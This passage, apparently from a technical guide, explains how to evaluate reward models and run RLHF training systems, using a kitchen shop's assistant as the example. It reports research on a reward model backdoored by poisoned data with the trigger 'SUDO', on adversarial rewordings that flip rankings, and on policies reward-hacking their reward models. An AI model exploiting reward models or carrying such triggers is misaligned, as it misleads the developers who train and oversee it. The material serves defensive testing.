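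Accuracy well above the ceiling is a warning that test prompts may have leaked into the training set, or that the reward model may have learned a bias most annotators share, such as Maria's preference for reassuring answers.

More labels per comparison raise the ceiling. If each annotator is right 84% of the time (q = 0.84), the majority of three is right about 93% of the time. Labeling 300 of the test comparisons three times each would cost about $3,000 at the shop's rate.

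### Calibration and close pairs

A reward model is well calibrated if its probabilities match people's choices. When it gives answer A a 70% chance of being preferred, annotators should pick A about 70% of the time. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) argues that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order, since stretching or squeezing the scores doesn't change which answer scores highest. That is true when a team uses the scores to select answers, but reinforcement learning also responds to the gaps between scores. If all the gaps are twice as large as they should be, the KL penalty has only half its intended weight relative to the reward.

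To measure calibration, the team groups comparisons by the reward model's predicted probability and checks how often labelers chose the response it scored higher. Suppose the model gives that response a 60% chance of being chosen in 400 comparisons, 75% in 300 and 90% in 300, and labelers choose it 60%, 72% and 81% of the time. The gaps are 0, 3 and 9 percentage points, and their average, weighted by the number of comparisons, is 3.6 points. This average is called the expected calibration error. The model's overall accuracy is about 70%, but it is overconfident in the two higher groups, especially the 90% group.

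This calculation is misleading if the team always lists the preferred answer first, because the first answer then wins every comparison, whatever the reward model predicted. Shen and colleagues and *RewardUQ* (2026) both avoid this by entering each pair in both orders.

A reward model trained on bad data can still have a low calibration error. When Shen and colleagues reversed 30% of the labels in UltraFeedback, a reward model with 7 billion parameters kept 93% of its peak accuracy. But its probabilities moved closer to 50%, and its calibration error on that dataset fell from 0.183 to 0.086 because an unsure model makes few confident mistakes. The shop should check accuracy, calibration error and the spread of the probabilities together.

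Overconfidence is easy to correct. *WildReward* (2026) fitted a two-parameter curve from score differences to probabilities on half of its test data, and the error on the other half was under 3%. For the comparisons with three labels, the share of people who would prefer each answer is a better target than a single choice. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) proposes predicting this share, so a pair that splits annotators evenly should get a probability near 50%.

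The team should also report accuracy separately for "much better" and "slightly better" judgments. The simulated annotators in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* mislabel close pairs more often. With the paper's default settings, they choose correctly 95% of the time when two scores differ by 3, and 55% of the time when they differ by 0.2. Low accuracy on close pairs may therefore come from wrong labels, while low accuracy on clear pairs is a problem with the reward model.

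### Rewriting answers without changing their meaning

If a reward model prefers an answer about returning a kettle because it gives the right deadline, it should still prefer that answer when "send it back" is changed to "return it". *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tested four reward models on pairs of answers they had initially ranked correctly. The pairs came from Anthropic's data on harmless answers and from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

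In the rewording test, a program found the five places in each answer where the wording most affected the score. GPT-4o then rewrote those places without changing the meaning, and the program repeated this up to 15 times or until the ranking flipped. In another test, the researchers added a warning to the better answer, such as "this response may be harmful or misleading", and an endorsement to the worse one. They tried up to five such pairs of phrases. The table gives the share of correct rankings that flipped for the three reward models with ordinary training data:

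| Reward model | Rewording, harmlessness | Rewording, TruthfulQA | Added phrases, harmlessness | Added phrases, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters | 41.0% | 63.1% | 36.0% | 85.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 4 billion parameters | 37.8% | 64.1% | 33.1% | 71.9% |
| Beaver, 7 billion parameters | 53.2% | 60.0% | 76.0% | 99.4% |

The program kept searching until it found a rewording that flipped the ranking, so these rates don't measure how often ordinary rewording would flip one. The reward models were also weak on this data before any rewording. The larger Skywork model ranked only 61.9% of the harmlessness pairs and 28.4% of the TruthfulQA pairs correctly. Some of the rewording may also have changed the meaning. In one of the paper's examples, the reworded version of a serious reply about drinking starts with "Wow", and a person might reasonably like it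 less. An answer that includes a warning not to trust it arguably deserves a lower score too.

Still, a deliberate search is a fair comparison for reinforcement learning, which also tries many wordings and keeps those that score well. The policy has no access to the reward model's internals, and the KL penalty limits how far it can move from the starting model, but training gives it far more than 15 attempts.

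The fourth reward model had a backdoor because 10% of its training data was deliberately poisoned. Adding "SUDO" to the prompt flipped more than 92% of its correct rankings on both datasets. A team that downloads a reward model has no simple way to rule out such a trigger, so it has reason to prefer a source it trusts.

The researchers could repair some flipped rankings without retraining the reward model. They used a sparse autoencoder to separate the model's internal activity into many features, most of them inactive at any moment, and learned a correction to the score from those features. For the larger Skywork model on harmlessness data, the correction restored 81.3% of the rankings flipped by added phrases but only 20.5% of those flipped by rewording. With new phrases, it restored 68.7%.

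The shop can run a milder version of the test. It takes 200 pairs of answers with a clear winner, has a language model rewrite each answer once, and asks staff to discard any rewrite that changes the content or tone. If the reward model's ranking flips on more than a few of the remaining pairs, the model depends too much on wording.

### Checking for shortcuts

Length and formatting are the features most often suspected of biasing a reward model, and the shop has already checked the public reward model for a bias towards long answers. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) also measures whether an answer is a refusal, how toxic it is and how closely it resembles the prompt. The paper reports that each feature had only a weak effect by itself but that combinations influenced the learned preferences, so checking features one at a time can miss a problem.

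Longer answers are sometimes better, so a correlation between length and score isn't necessarily a fault. The team should compare how often the reward model and the annotators choose the longer answer. If annotators choose it in 55% of the test pairs and the reward model does so in 68%, the 13-point difference comes from the model using length as a shortcut for quality.

Controlled pairs give a clearer result. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes RM-Bench as a test of whether a reward model's scores respond to small changes in content but not to changes in style. For the shop, one answer could give the correct 30-day deadline in a plain sentence, and another could give 60 days under a bold heading with three bullet points. The team then swaps the styles. If the reward model prefers the 30-day answer only when it has the bullet points, its scores depend on the layout.

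Some reward models write out their reasons before choosing, which makes shortcuts easier to spot. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two of these, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. Their accuracy differed by less than a point on each of three benchmarks. But when they picked the right answer, RRM-32B gave an unsound reason 37% to 62% of the time, compared with 20% to 40% for Qwen3-14B. In the paper's illustration, someone has frozen during a presentation, and a reward model correctly prefers a sympathetic reply but gives the reply's bulleted list as the reason.

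Lai and colleagues then used each reward model to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on other tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. Two runs can't establish that bad reasons caused the collapse, and a model's written reasons may not be what determined its choice. Another limitation is that Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasons and did the marking. Still, the result shows that a benchmark score can be a poor guide to what happens in training.

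### A best-of-N trial with human judges

None of these tests covers the highest-scoring answers, which matter most. If a score is part quality and part error, picking the top score also favors answers whose errors raised their scores. Suppose that quality and error vary equally and independently, both following a bell curve. The best-scoring of 64 answers will have a score about 3.3 units above average but quality only about 1.7 units above average, where a unit is the standard deviation of quality. Under these assumptions, quality still rises with the number of answers, but more slowly than the score. Quality falls when a few bad answers earn extremely high scores, because a larger set of answers is more likely to include them.

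The shop can look for such answers before it pays for a training run. It takes 200 new customer questions and has the assistant write 64 answers to each. For each question, the reward model picks the answer it scores highest among the first 4, the first 16 and all 64. Annotators then compare the first answer with the pick from 4, the pick from 4 with the pick from 16, and the pick from 16 with the pick from 64, without knowing which is which.

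The two picks will be the same answer about a quarter of the time, which leaves around 150 comparisons per step and 450 in total. Collecting all 450 takes 37.5 hours and costs $1,500. The margin of error at each step is about 8 points, so a new pick has to win roughly 58% of the time before the team can rule out luck. The team needs new comparisons because stored ones contain few answers with such high scores.

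Suppose the reward model's pick from 16 answers beats its pick from 4 in 61% of human comparisons, but its pick from 64 beats its pick from 16 in only 41%. Human approval peaks at around 16, even though the reward model's score is still rising. The team should read the answers that lost, add those comparisons to the training data, retrain the reward model and repeat the trial with new questions. If approval is already falling at 4, reinforcement learning against this reward model would waste money.

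Reinforcement learning uses more KL divergence for the same improvement (see "How many comparisons a reward model needs"), so the peak can't be used to set its KL limit. The team should instead save checkpoints during training, have annotators compare each with the previous one, and stop when they no longer prefer the newer one.

### How well benchmarks predict the trained policy

A public benchmark could save this work if its scores predicted how well a policy turns out. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models with 1,865 prompts on factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and ties between equally correct answers. In most categories, the reward model must pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Most of the prompts are unpublished questions from real users, so reward models are less likely to have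 trained on them. Reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench.

The ties category contains questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong should be larger than the spread among right answers. Otherwise the policy can gain more reward by switching from "green" to "red" than by correcting a wrong answer.

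Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers to questions from seven tests other than the benchmark. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its picks was 0.87. They then trained a policy with PPO against each of 17 reward models. Reward models with very low benchmark scores produced weaker policies, but those that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good ones.

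Some high-scoring reward models barely helped. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different starting models, or when the reward model had trained on different kinds of prompts from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues advise teams to train their own model with a top reward model's recipe instead of downloading the finished one. For the shop, this makes borrowing a public reward model riskier unless it came from the same starting model as the assistant.

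*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the best reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse policies. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), vulnerability to reward hacking mattered more than RewardBench scores. Training against a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise scores by making answers longer, while answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter model.

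Benchmarks seem to predict a trained policy's results better when they match the task. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies against 17 reward models. Scores on its own benchmark of cultural knowledge explained more than 60% of the variation in the policies' results, while scores on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) also reports that its scores track the results of trained policies more closely than other benchmarks' scores do. Both papers promote their own benchmarks, but the finding is plausible, and it is a reason to prefer the shop's 1,000 comparisons to any public leaderboard.

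### Why a more accurate reward model can train a worse policy

Accuracy is the share of pairs that a reward model puts in the right order, regardless of the gaps between scores. Suppose the assistant is equally likely to write any of four kettle answers, A, B, C and D, listed from best to worst. One reward model scores them 0.53, 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50, so all six pairs are in the right order. Another scores them 2.0, 0, 0.1 and 0.2. It puts B, C and D in reverse order, so its accuracy is 50%.

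Reinforcement learning raises an answer's probability in proportion to how far its score exceeds the policy's average. Answer A exceeds the average by 0.015 with the accurate reward model and by 1.425 with the inaccurate one, about 95 times as much. The assistant will therefore learn to write A much sooner from the inaccurate reward model, and once it has, the order of B, C and D hardly matters.

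Razin and colleagues call the spread of scores across a policy's likely answers the reward variance. They prove that, however accurate the reward model is, the time needed to raise quality by a fixed amount has a lower bound that scales as the variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance to an eighth therefore doubles the bound.

They tested the idea by training a 2.8-billion-parameter policy against their five reward models and a sixth made by compressing the gold model's scores into a narrower range. The sixth had perfect accuracy and the lowest variance, and it improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. All the scores were on the same overall scale, so the difference was not just due to the other models giving larger scores. After one pass through the prompts, the correlation with real improvement was 0.83 for variance and −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's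 own answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94.

Much of the negative correlation comes from the sixth reward model, which the researchers designed to be accurate but unhelpful. Accuracy also matters more as training goes on. With the less accurate reward models, real quality levelled off sooner and could start to fall. In another experiment, with public reward models, training against the one with the highest variance raised that model's score the most, but it was too inaccurate for real quality to rise as well. The best reward model also depended on the starting policy, because answers that are common for one policy may be rare for another.

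This explains why RewardBench 2 predicts best-of-N results much better than PPO results. Best-of-N selection depends only on the order of the scores, while PPO training also depends on the gaps between them. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N.

Some reward model errors can help training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, simulated a policy that could write one excellent answer worth 1, one mediocre answer worth 0.8 and many bad ones worth −1. When the mediocre answer was much more common at the start, training on the true values kept the policy on that answer for a long time. When the reward model wrongly scored the mediocre answer at −1, the policy went straight to the excellent one. The shop's assistant often gives a mediocre answer too, politely suggesting that the customer contact customer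 support. If the reward model gives this a middling score, early training could make it more common.

Shang and colleagues proposed a measure of accuracy that doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if the worse answer still scores below the policy's average. They trained four language models against 13 reward models each. The new measure usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4. No test on stored comparisons can yet replace a short training run with human judges.

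### What to do when a test fails

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next step | Would more comparisons help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy is much lower on new prompts than on training prompts | Too few kinds of question | Collect answers to different questions | Yes |
| Accuracy is low and annotators rarely agree | Unclear guidelines or many close calls | Revise the guidelines and run another pilot | Not until the guidelines are clear |
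| Accuracy is low for one annotator | A misunderstanding or different values | Ask for reasons and get second opinions | No |
| Accuracy is high on public data but low on the assistant's answers | The training answers came from other models | Compare the assistant's own answers | Yes, but only on those answers |
| Accuracy is close to the ceiling and has stopped rising | Disagreement between annotators limits the score | Move on to the best-of-N trial | Very little |
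| Probabilities are too extreme | Overconfidence | Rescale the scores on held-out data | Usually unnecessary |
| Rankings flip after rewording | Reliance on particular words | Add reworded copies with the same labels, or try another reward model | New labels are probably not the first need |
| Long or heavily formatted answers win too often | A shortcut in the training data | Add pairs in which the short or plain answer is better | Yes, if they break the pattern |
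| Human approval falls as N rises | Bad answers with very high scores | Label the top-scoring answers and retrain | Yes, on top-scoring answers |
| Accuracy is good but the policy barely improves | Scores too close together on the policy's answers | Check reward variance and try a reward model from the same lineage | Yes, if they compare the policy's own answers |

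## The computing system for a training run

Once the reward model has passed its tests, the kitchen shop can train the assistant. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the training run fits on one rented machine with eight GPUs, the processors that handle most AI computation, and a cheaper version fits on a single GPU. The largest published runs of 2026 used more than 10,000 GPUs. At either scale, the hard parts are fitting several models into memory and keeping the GPUs busy while the slowest answers finish.

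### One update from start to finish

The shop might use 64 customer questions in each update, with eight answers to each question.

1. A control program sends the questions to the generators, which are copies of the policy running on software built for fast writing, such as vLLM or SGLang.
2. The generators write 512 answers, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. These answers are the rollouts. The generators also record the probability the policy gave to each token.
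3. The reward model scores each finished answer. The frozen starting model works out how likely it would have been to write the same tokens, which gives the KL penalty.
4. The trainer, a separate program, turns the scores into advantages. An advantage measures how much better an answer did than expected. The trainer raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers the probability of the rest.
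5. The trainer copies the new weights to the generators, and the next update begins.

The shop's model takes up 16 GB at two bytes per parameter, so copying it is quick. RadixArk's *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes an open-source training system, reports copy times of 2.7 seconds for a model with 30 billion parameters and 53 seconds for one with a trillion. Writing each piece of the model directly into the memory of the generator that needs it cut the time for the larger model to about 7 seconds. On a single machine, this method was up to 70% slower than an ordinary broadcast, so the shop should leave it off.

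A failed copy is easy to miss, because a generator with old weights still writes fluent answers. RadixArk tests for this by filling the generators' memory with random values before the first copy and then comparing their weights with the trainer's, since any part the copy skipped will still be random. The shop should run this kind of test once when it sets up the system.

### PPO's four models and the memory they need

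PPO, the algorithm used for InstructGPT, needs four models: the policy, the reward model, a reference model (the frozen starting model used to compute the KL penalty), and a value model. The value model trains alongside the policy and predicts an answer's final score from the part written so far.

The value model helps because the reward model gives only one score for a whole answer. If the predicted score drops from 1.0 after "You can return the kettle" to 0.2 after "within 60 days", training attributes most of the low score to the tokens for the deadline.

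PPO often takes several training steps on the same answers, so it limits how much each token can change. For a token with advantage A, it maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

Here ρ is the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability before the update, and clip keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2 and a good token's probability has risen from 0.10 to 0.12, raising it further does not increase the objective.

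Many newer systems drop the value model and use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each answer with the others to the same question:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four answers about a kettle score 1.8, 1.2, 0.6 and 0.4, the mean is 1.0 and the standard deviation is about 0.55, so their advantages are 1.46, 0.37, −0.73 and −1.10. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage.

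Dividing by the standard deviation is riskier with a reward model than with a program that marks answers right or wrong. When the program gives every answer in a group the same mark, the group provides no training signal and the system can discard it. But a reward model almost never gives exactly equal scores. Four equally good answers might score 1.01, 1.00, 1.00 and 0.99, and the top one would still get an advantage of 1.41. The policy would then learn from noise as strongly as from a real difference. The system can avoid this by discarding groups whose scores are very close together.

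The memory each model needs depends mostly on whether it is being trained. A frozen model needs 2 bytes per parameter for its weights. A trained model typically needs 16, made up of 2 for the weights, 2 for the gradients and 12 for the optimiser state, which consists of a more precise copy of the weights and two running averages of past gradients. If all the models have 8 billion parameters, the totals are:

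| Method | Trained models | Frozen models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Policy and value model, 256 GB | Reference and reward models, 32 GB | 288 GB |
| GRPO | Policy, 128 GB | Reference and reward models, 32 GB | 160 GB |
| DPO | Policy, 128 GB | Reference model, 16 GB | 144 GB |

DPO, which trains directly on stored comparisons, can drop to 128 GB if the team computes the reference model's probabilities beforehand.

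These totals leave out activations, the intermediate results that training keeps to compute gradients. They also leave out the generators' caches, which store intermediate results for the text so far so that the model can reuse them for each new token. With the layout of Llama 3's 8-billion-parameter model, the cache takes about 131 KB per token. Generating 64 answers at once takes 8.4 GB of cache if each question and answer total 1,000 tokens. At 16,000 tokens each, it takes 134 GB, more than the policy's whole training state. Generators on separate GPUs also need their own 16 GB copy of the policy.

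A team short of memory can move idle models out of GPU memory. Miles runs the policy and the value model on the same GPUs and moves the policy out while the value model needs the space. It can also store the optimiser state on disk and load it a piece at a time, which slows updates.

Low-rank adapters (LoRA) save much more memory. The team freezes the model and trains a small set of added matrices that adjust its output. If these matrices contain 80 million parameters, 1% of the model, they need about 1.3 GB at 16 bytes per parameter. With the 16 GB frozen model, the policy takes about 17 GB instead of 128 GB. Switching the adapter off recovers the starting model, so the shop doesn't need a separate reference model. Adding the reward model brings GRPO to about 33 GB, which leaves plenty of room on an 80 GB GPU.

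Adapters also speed up the copying step, since only the adapter changes. But as RadixArk points out, they reduce the work only in training and copying. The generators still have to run the full model for every token.

### Why generation takes most of the time

A trainer can process all the tokens in a finished answer at once, but a generator has to write them one at a time, and for each token it must move the model's weights from the GPU's memory to its processing units. An Nvidia H100 can move about 3.35 terabytes per second, so moving 16 GB of weights takes about 5 milliseconds. A 2,000-token answer therefore takes at least about 10 seconds, and a 16,000-token answer at least 76, however fast the chip can calculate. *ReFlow* (Tian, Su and colleagues, 2026) puts generation at around 80% of total training time.

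Writing many answers in parallel helps, because one pass through the weights can produce the next token of every answer. The benefit shrinks as answers finish. Chikhi, Zuin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning*, measure the loss with a simple ratio:

share of slots in use = total tokens written / (number of answers × length of the longest)

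A batch of 64 answers with a mean length of 2,000 tokens contains 128,000 tokens. If the answers start together and the longest is 16,000 tokens, the generator keeps all 64 slots open for 16,000 steps. That is room for 1,024,000 tokens, so the slots are busy only 12.5% of the time.

Modern generation software can put a new question into a slot as soon as an answer finishes, so the real figure is higher while questions remain in the queue. This stops helping near the end of a batch if the next batch can't start until the new weights are ready.

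Chikhi and colleagues trained a small model to predict answer lengths, so that answers of similar length could share a batch. Sorting all the questions from short to long gave the trainer too many answers early on and too few later, so they mixed short and long batches while keeping the answers within each batch similar in length. This scheduling cut the average time per update by 10.9%. The complete system cut it by up to 62.5% compared with verl, a widely used open framework, so most of that difference probably came from other parts of the system.

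The shop has less to gain from faster generation. If its answers average 160 tokens and the longest has 400, the slots are busy 40% of the time even without refilling, and the whole batch takes only a few seconds to generate. Training may take as long as generation, because the trainer also has to process every question and any policy text attached to it. The 80% figure applies better to models that reason at length or use tools.

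### Shared or separate hardware

Generation and training can take turns on the same GPUs. This is the simplest arrangement for a small team, and every answer comes from the latest weights, but moving models in and out of memory takes time. For a 30-billion-parameter model, Miles took 24 seconds to move the training state out and 8.9 seconds to bring it back. Keeping the optimiser state on disk throughout reduced these times to 5.2 and 1.3 seconds.

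With separate GPUs, nothing has to be moved off a GPU, but the team has to guess how many GPUs each side needs. In tests by Tian and colleagues with a 4-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs, some splits spent as much as 60% of each update waiting. The best split can also change during training as answers get longer or shorter.

Running generation and training on separate hardware saves little time if they still wait for each other. *RolloutPipe* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied a synchronous system, in which training starts only when every answer in the round is ready. The trainer was idle 47% to 52% of the time. In one case, the first group of answers was ready after 200 seconds and the last after 400, so the trainer could not use the first group for another 200 seconds.

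The system sends each group of answers to the trainer as soon as it is complete, while the generators keep working on the others. It prioritizes the groups that the next training step needs. The generators' weights don't change until the round is over, so no answer comes from outdated weights. The system cut the time from the start of generation to the end of training by 30.7% to 42.3%. This is a large share of the possible gain, because perfect overlap could save only half the time when generation and training take about equally long. The tests used a model with 1.7 billion parameters and questions with checkable answers.

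The choice of algorithm affects this kind of overlap. Chen and colleagues explain that PPO can train on a single answer, but GRPO has to wait for the whole group because each answer's advantage depends on the group's mean and standard deviation. In a group of eight, one very long answer can therefore delay training on seven short ones.

### Training on answers from older weights

Asynchronous training removes the wait between rounds. The generators keep producing answers while the trainer works, and the trainer uses whatever answers are ready. The trainer may update the weights several times after an answer is generated and before using it. The number of these updates is called the policy lag.

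Reflection AI's *BEAM MODEL TECHNICAL REPORT* (2026) shows why large runs use asynchronous training. Reflection trained Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters, mainly on software, mathematics and other tasks that can take many steps. The median rollout took about 12 minutes, but around 2% took more than an hour. In about one training step in five, at least one rollout had taken more than six hours. A synchronous system would have left thousands of GPUs idle until that rollout finished. With asynchronous training, the tokens came from model versions that were on average five behind the trainer's.

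A single answer can also span several versions of the model's weights. Reflection's generators switched to new weights in the middle of an answer. RadixArk measures the lag of a group of answers by the oldest weights used to generate any part of it, so one slow answer can make the whole group count as stale. Miles discards groups whose lag exceeds a set limit, which wastes the work of generating them.

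Lag makes the training signal less reliable. An advantage measures how well an answer did compared with what the older policy would write, but the current policy may no longer make the same mistakes. If the assistant no longer apologises three times in one answer, penalising old answers that do so wastes an update, and rewarding skills it has since mastered may push it too far. Tian and colleagues found that each further increase in lag saved less time, and that too much lag made training unstable.

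DeepSeek (2026) describes another side effect from training DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model with 552 billion main parameters. Short answers finish first, so they dominate the earliest batches, and the policy can adapt too closely to them. DeepSeek discards some of these early answers and limits how many answers each dataset can have in progress. It also caps the proportion of outdated data and ignores tokens generated with weights that are too old.

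It also matters when the system starts new prompts. When DeepSeek added a full batch of prompts after each update, its training measurements swung sharply. Starting a new prompt only when a whole group of answers had finished left the system waiting for slow answers. DeepSeek settled on counting finished answers across all groups and starting a new prompt whenever enough had finished to make room for it.

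DeepSeek trains asynchronously while using the same GPUs for generation and training, which Miles does not allow. When enough answers are ready for training, the system stops generation at the next token and saves the unfinished answers, then later resumes them with the new weights. The team doesn't have to choose a fixed split of GPUs between generation and training, but it needs software that can stop and restart thousands of answers without losing any.

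Tian and colleagues reduce the need for new answers by training on recent ones more than once. Their system mixes fresh answers with selected older ones and moves GPUs between generation and training as demand changes. It processed up to 2.06 times as much training data per second as other systems, with similar or better results. Reusing a fixed share of the previous step's answers slowed learning and led to a worse model, so the gain depends on choosing carefully which answers to reuse. Reusing answers makes sense for the shop only if generation is the bottleneck in its run.

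### When the generator and trainer disagree

Even with identical weights, the generator and the trainer can give the same token different probabilities because they use different software, which may round numbers differently or add them in a different order. The differences are usually tiny, but training relies on comparing these probabilities, so the policy can learn from rounding errors.

Reflection AI measured the KL divergence between generator and trainer. It was 0.000087 per token immediately after a restart, when there was no policy lag, and the median during normal training was 0.00022. On these figures, roughly 40% of the divergence during normal training came from the software, even after Reflection had removed several causes of mismatch, and the rest came from lag.

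The standard correction gives each token a weight based on the ratio

w = probability under the trainer / probability recorded by the generator

If the generator gave a token a probability of 0.10 and the trainer gives it 0.30, the ratio is 3. Truncated importance sampling uses this ratio as the token's weight but caps it, by default at 2 in Miles, which limits the token's effect on the update. A stricter method gives the token a weight of 0. Weighting by the same ratio also partly corrects for policy lag, but it can't supply answers that the current policy would write and the older one never did.

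It is better to remove the larger causes first:

| Cause of mismatch | Correction | Does the shop need it? |
|---|---|---|
| The trainer splits an answer into different tokens from the ones the generator wrote | Pass on the generator's exact tokens | Yes, especially for conversations with several turns |
| The generator rules out very unlikely tokens before choosing | Make the trainer rule out the same ones | Only if it uses this kind of sampling |
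| The two programs store numbers in different formats | Use the same format, with extra precision where errors matter most | Yes; 16-bit weights on both sides are a safe start |
| A mixture-of-experts model sends a token through different parts of the network | Record the generator's choice and repeat it in training | No, if the model uses all its parameters for every token |

The first cause is that a typical chat program turns the model's tokens into text and then splits the text into tokens again for the next turn. The second split can produce different tokens for the same words, in which case the trainer would adjust probabilities for tokens the policy never generated. RadixArk therefore has the server keep the original tokens throughout a conversation.

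Miles can also make the two sides agree exactly by running matching calculations in a fixed order. In a test with a 4-billion-parameter model, this slowed generation and produced the same reward curve as ordinary settings, so exact agreement is better saved for finding faults. For everyday runs, the shop can track the average ratio and the share of tokens that reach the cap. If either changes suddenly after a software update, the software is more likely to be the cause than the reward model.

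### Which parts human feedback needs

These systems serve reinforcement learning in general, and most of their published results come from coding, mathematics and tool use. The main Beam run reached 1,920 GPUs for training and more than four times as many, 8,576, for generation. DeepSeek ran millions of sandboxes, closed environments where a model can run programs without damaging anything else. Much of this capacity was for tasks that take minutes or hours and need a program to check the result.

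A human-feedback run needs the same basic loop, including generators, a trainer, weight copying and saved checkpoints. Instead of test programs, it needs a reward model on a server that can score answers as fast as the generators produce them. An ordinary reward model processes each answer only once, which takes little time. An assistant that only answers questions doesn't need sandboxes. If the shop later lets it look up orders or issue refunds, it will need a copy of the order system so that mistakes during training don't affect real orders or refunds.

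Reflection also did a smaller run, much closer to RLHF, to improve Beam's conversation. A generative reward model, meaning a language model that writes its judgment as text, compared each answer with a fixed answer from another model and gave one of five verdicts. Scoring answers individually had worked less well, because the scores within each group of answers to the same prompt covered only about a quarter of the available range. A judge may favour whichever answer comes first, so Reflection kept the order the same for all answers to a prompt. Any bonus for position then cancelled out when GRPO subtracted the group's mean.

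In Reflection's first attempt, the policy improved for a while and then collapsed as it exploited the reward model. In the second, it soon stopped improving. Reflection got steady gains after it used stronger judges and better comparison answers, then fixed the remaining reward hacks. Its automated test predicted that the final model would beat the rival model GLM-5.2 in 56.5% of contests, and human judges preferred the final model in 56.3%.

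People had to stay involved throughout. Every two weeks, five annotators judged each pair of answers for 200 to 300 prompts, using the latest checkpoints. With one pair per prompt, that would be 1,000 to 1,500 judgments, or about $3,300 to $5,000 at the shop's rate of $3.33. The training system therefore has to save checkpoints that annotators can test, and let the team replace the reward model without rebuilding everything else. (Collecting feedback from customers and releasing new versions come up in "Keeping a deployed model in continuous training".)

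### What a small team can run

A machine with eight 80 GB GPUs has 640 GB of GPU memory, enough for full PPO with about 350 GB left for activations and caches. The rental cost is

number of updates × hours per update × GPUs × price per GPU-hour

A run of 500 one-minute updates uses about 67 GPU-hours and goes through 8,000 customer questions four times. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, the run costs about $200. At $10, it would cost less than $700, compared with $27,700 for the first 8,300 human comparisons. The shop can afford several failed runs, and its engineers' time will probably cost more than the GPUs.

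Larger models need much more computing time. RadixArk trained GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters, on 64 GPUs split equally between generation and training. The median update took 263 seconds, so 100 updates would take about 7.3 hours, or 470 GPU-hours. The average reward rose from 0.438 to 0.556, although RadixArk cautions that this gain can't be distinguished from chance on the basis of a single run. If Reflection had used its full 10,496 GPUs throughout its four-week campaign, it would have used about 7 million GPU-hours, roughly 100,000 times as many as the shop needs.

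A team can use an existing framework instead of writing its own training loop. Verl and OpenRLHF are free and open source, support PPO and GRPO, and can use a team's own reward model. Verl can run generation and training on the same GPUs or on separate ones. OpenRLHF uses vLLM for generation, DeepSpeed for training and Ray to coordinate the machines.

Miles is also open source, but a small team has to check which features work together. One of its two training programs can load a model straight from the format used by Hugging Face, the main public library of models, so it is quicker to set up. That program doesn't yet support adapters, but the other one does and can also handle much larger models.

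A rented training service removes most of the remaining hardware work. With Tinker, from Thinking Machines Lab, the team writes the training loop on its own computer, and the service generates answers and trains an adapter on an open model. The team still has to run its reward model somewhere and decide how to use the scores. It also has to send its customers' questions to another company, so it may need to remove names and order numbers first.

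For a first run, GRPO with an adapter, on shared hardware and with synchronous training, would suit the shop well. Synchronous training avoids policy lag, and because the shop's answers are short, little time is lost waiting for them to finish. If the GPUs are idle for much of each update, the team can overlap generation and training later.

Before it has a reward model, the team can test the whole training loop by using a small penalty for every word as the reward and running a few dozen updates. The assistant is wordy, so its answers should soon get shorter. If they don't, the fault is in the training system or its settings, and the team can look for it before any annotators are waiting on the system.

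## Keeping a deployed model in continuous training

After one round of RLHF, the kitchen shop's assistant writes shorter answers with return links. The reward model now has to rank pairs of good answers, and its training data contained few such pairs, so the team needs another round with comparisons of the new answers. Once the assistant is live, the team can also use customers' behaviour as feedback, but a bad update will reach real customers.

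### Why developers repeat RLHF

By 2022, Anthropic was updating its assistant about once a week. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that their reward models became less reliable at high scores, which they attributed to a lack of comparisons between very good answers. To collect more, they repeatedly trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers compare its answers, added these comparisons to the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies. Reinforcement learning makes a policy's answers more alike, so they collected comparisons from several snapshots of the policy at once.

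Their final reward model was right on 74% of test comparisons between answers from the initial models, but on only 67% of comparisons between answers from the repeatedly trained models, because good answers are harder to tell apart. If the shop's reward model loses a few points of accuracy in a later round, it hasn't necessarily become worse. The team can check by also testing it on the first round's comparisons.

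Bai and colleagues also tested whether the newer comparisons were better or just more numerous. They trained two policies with the same settings on about 44,000 comparisons each. One dataset covered only answers from the initial models, and the other was an even mixture from three stages of the project. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. ("Collecting comparisons, their cost, and ways to need fewer" covers how many labels this approach can save.)

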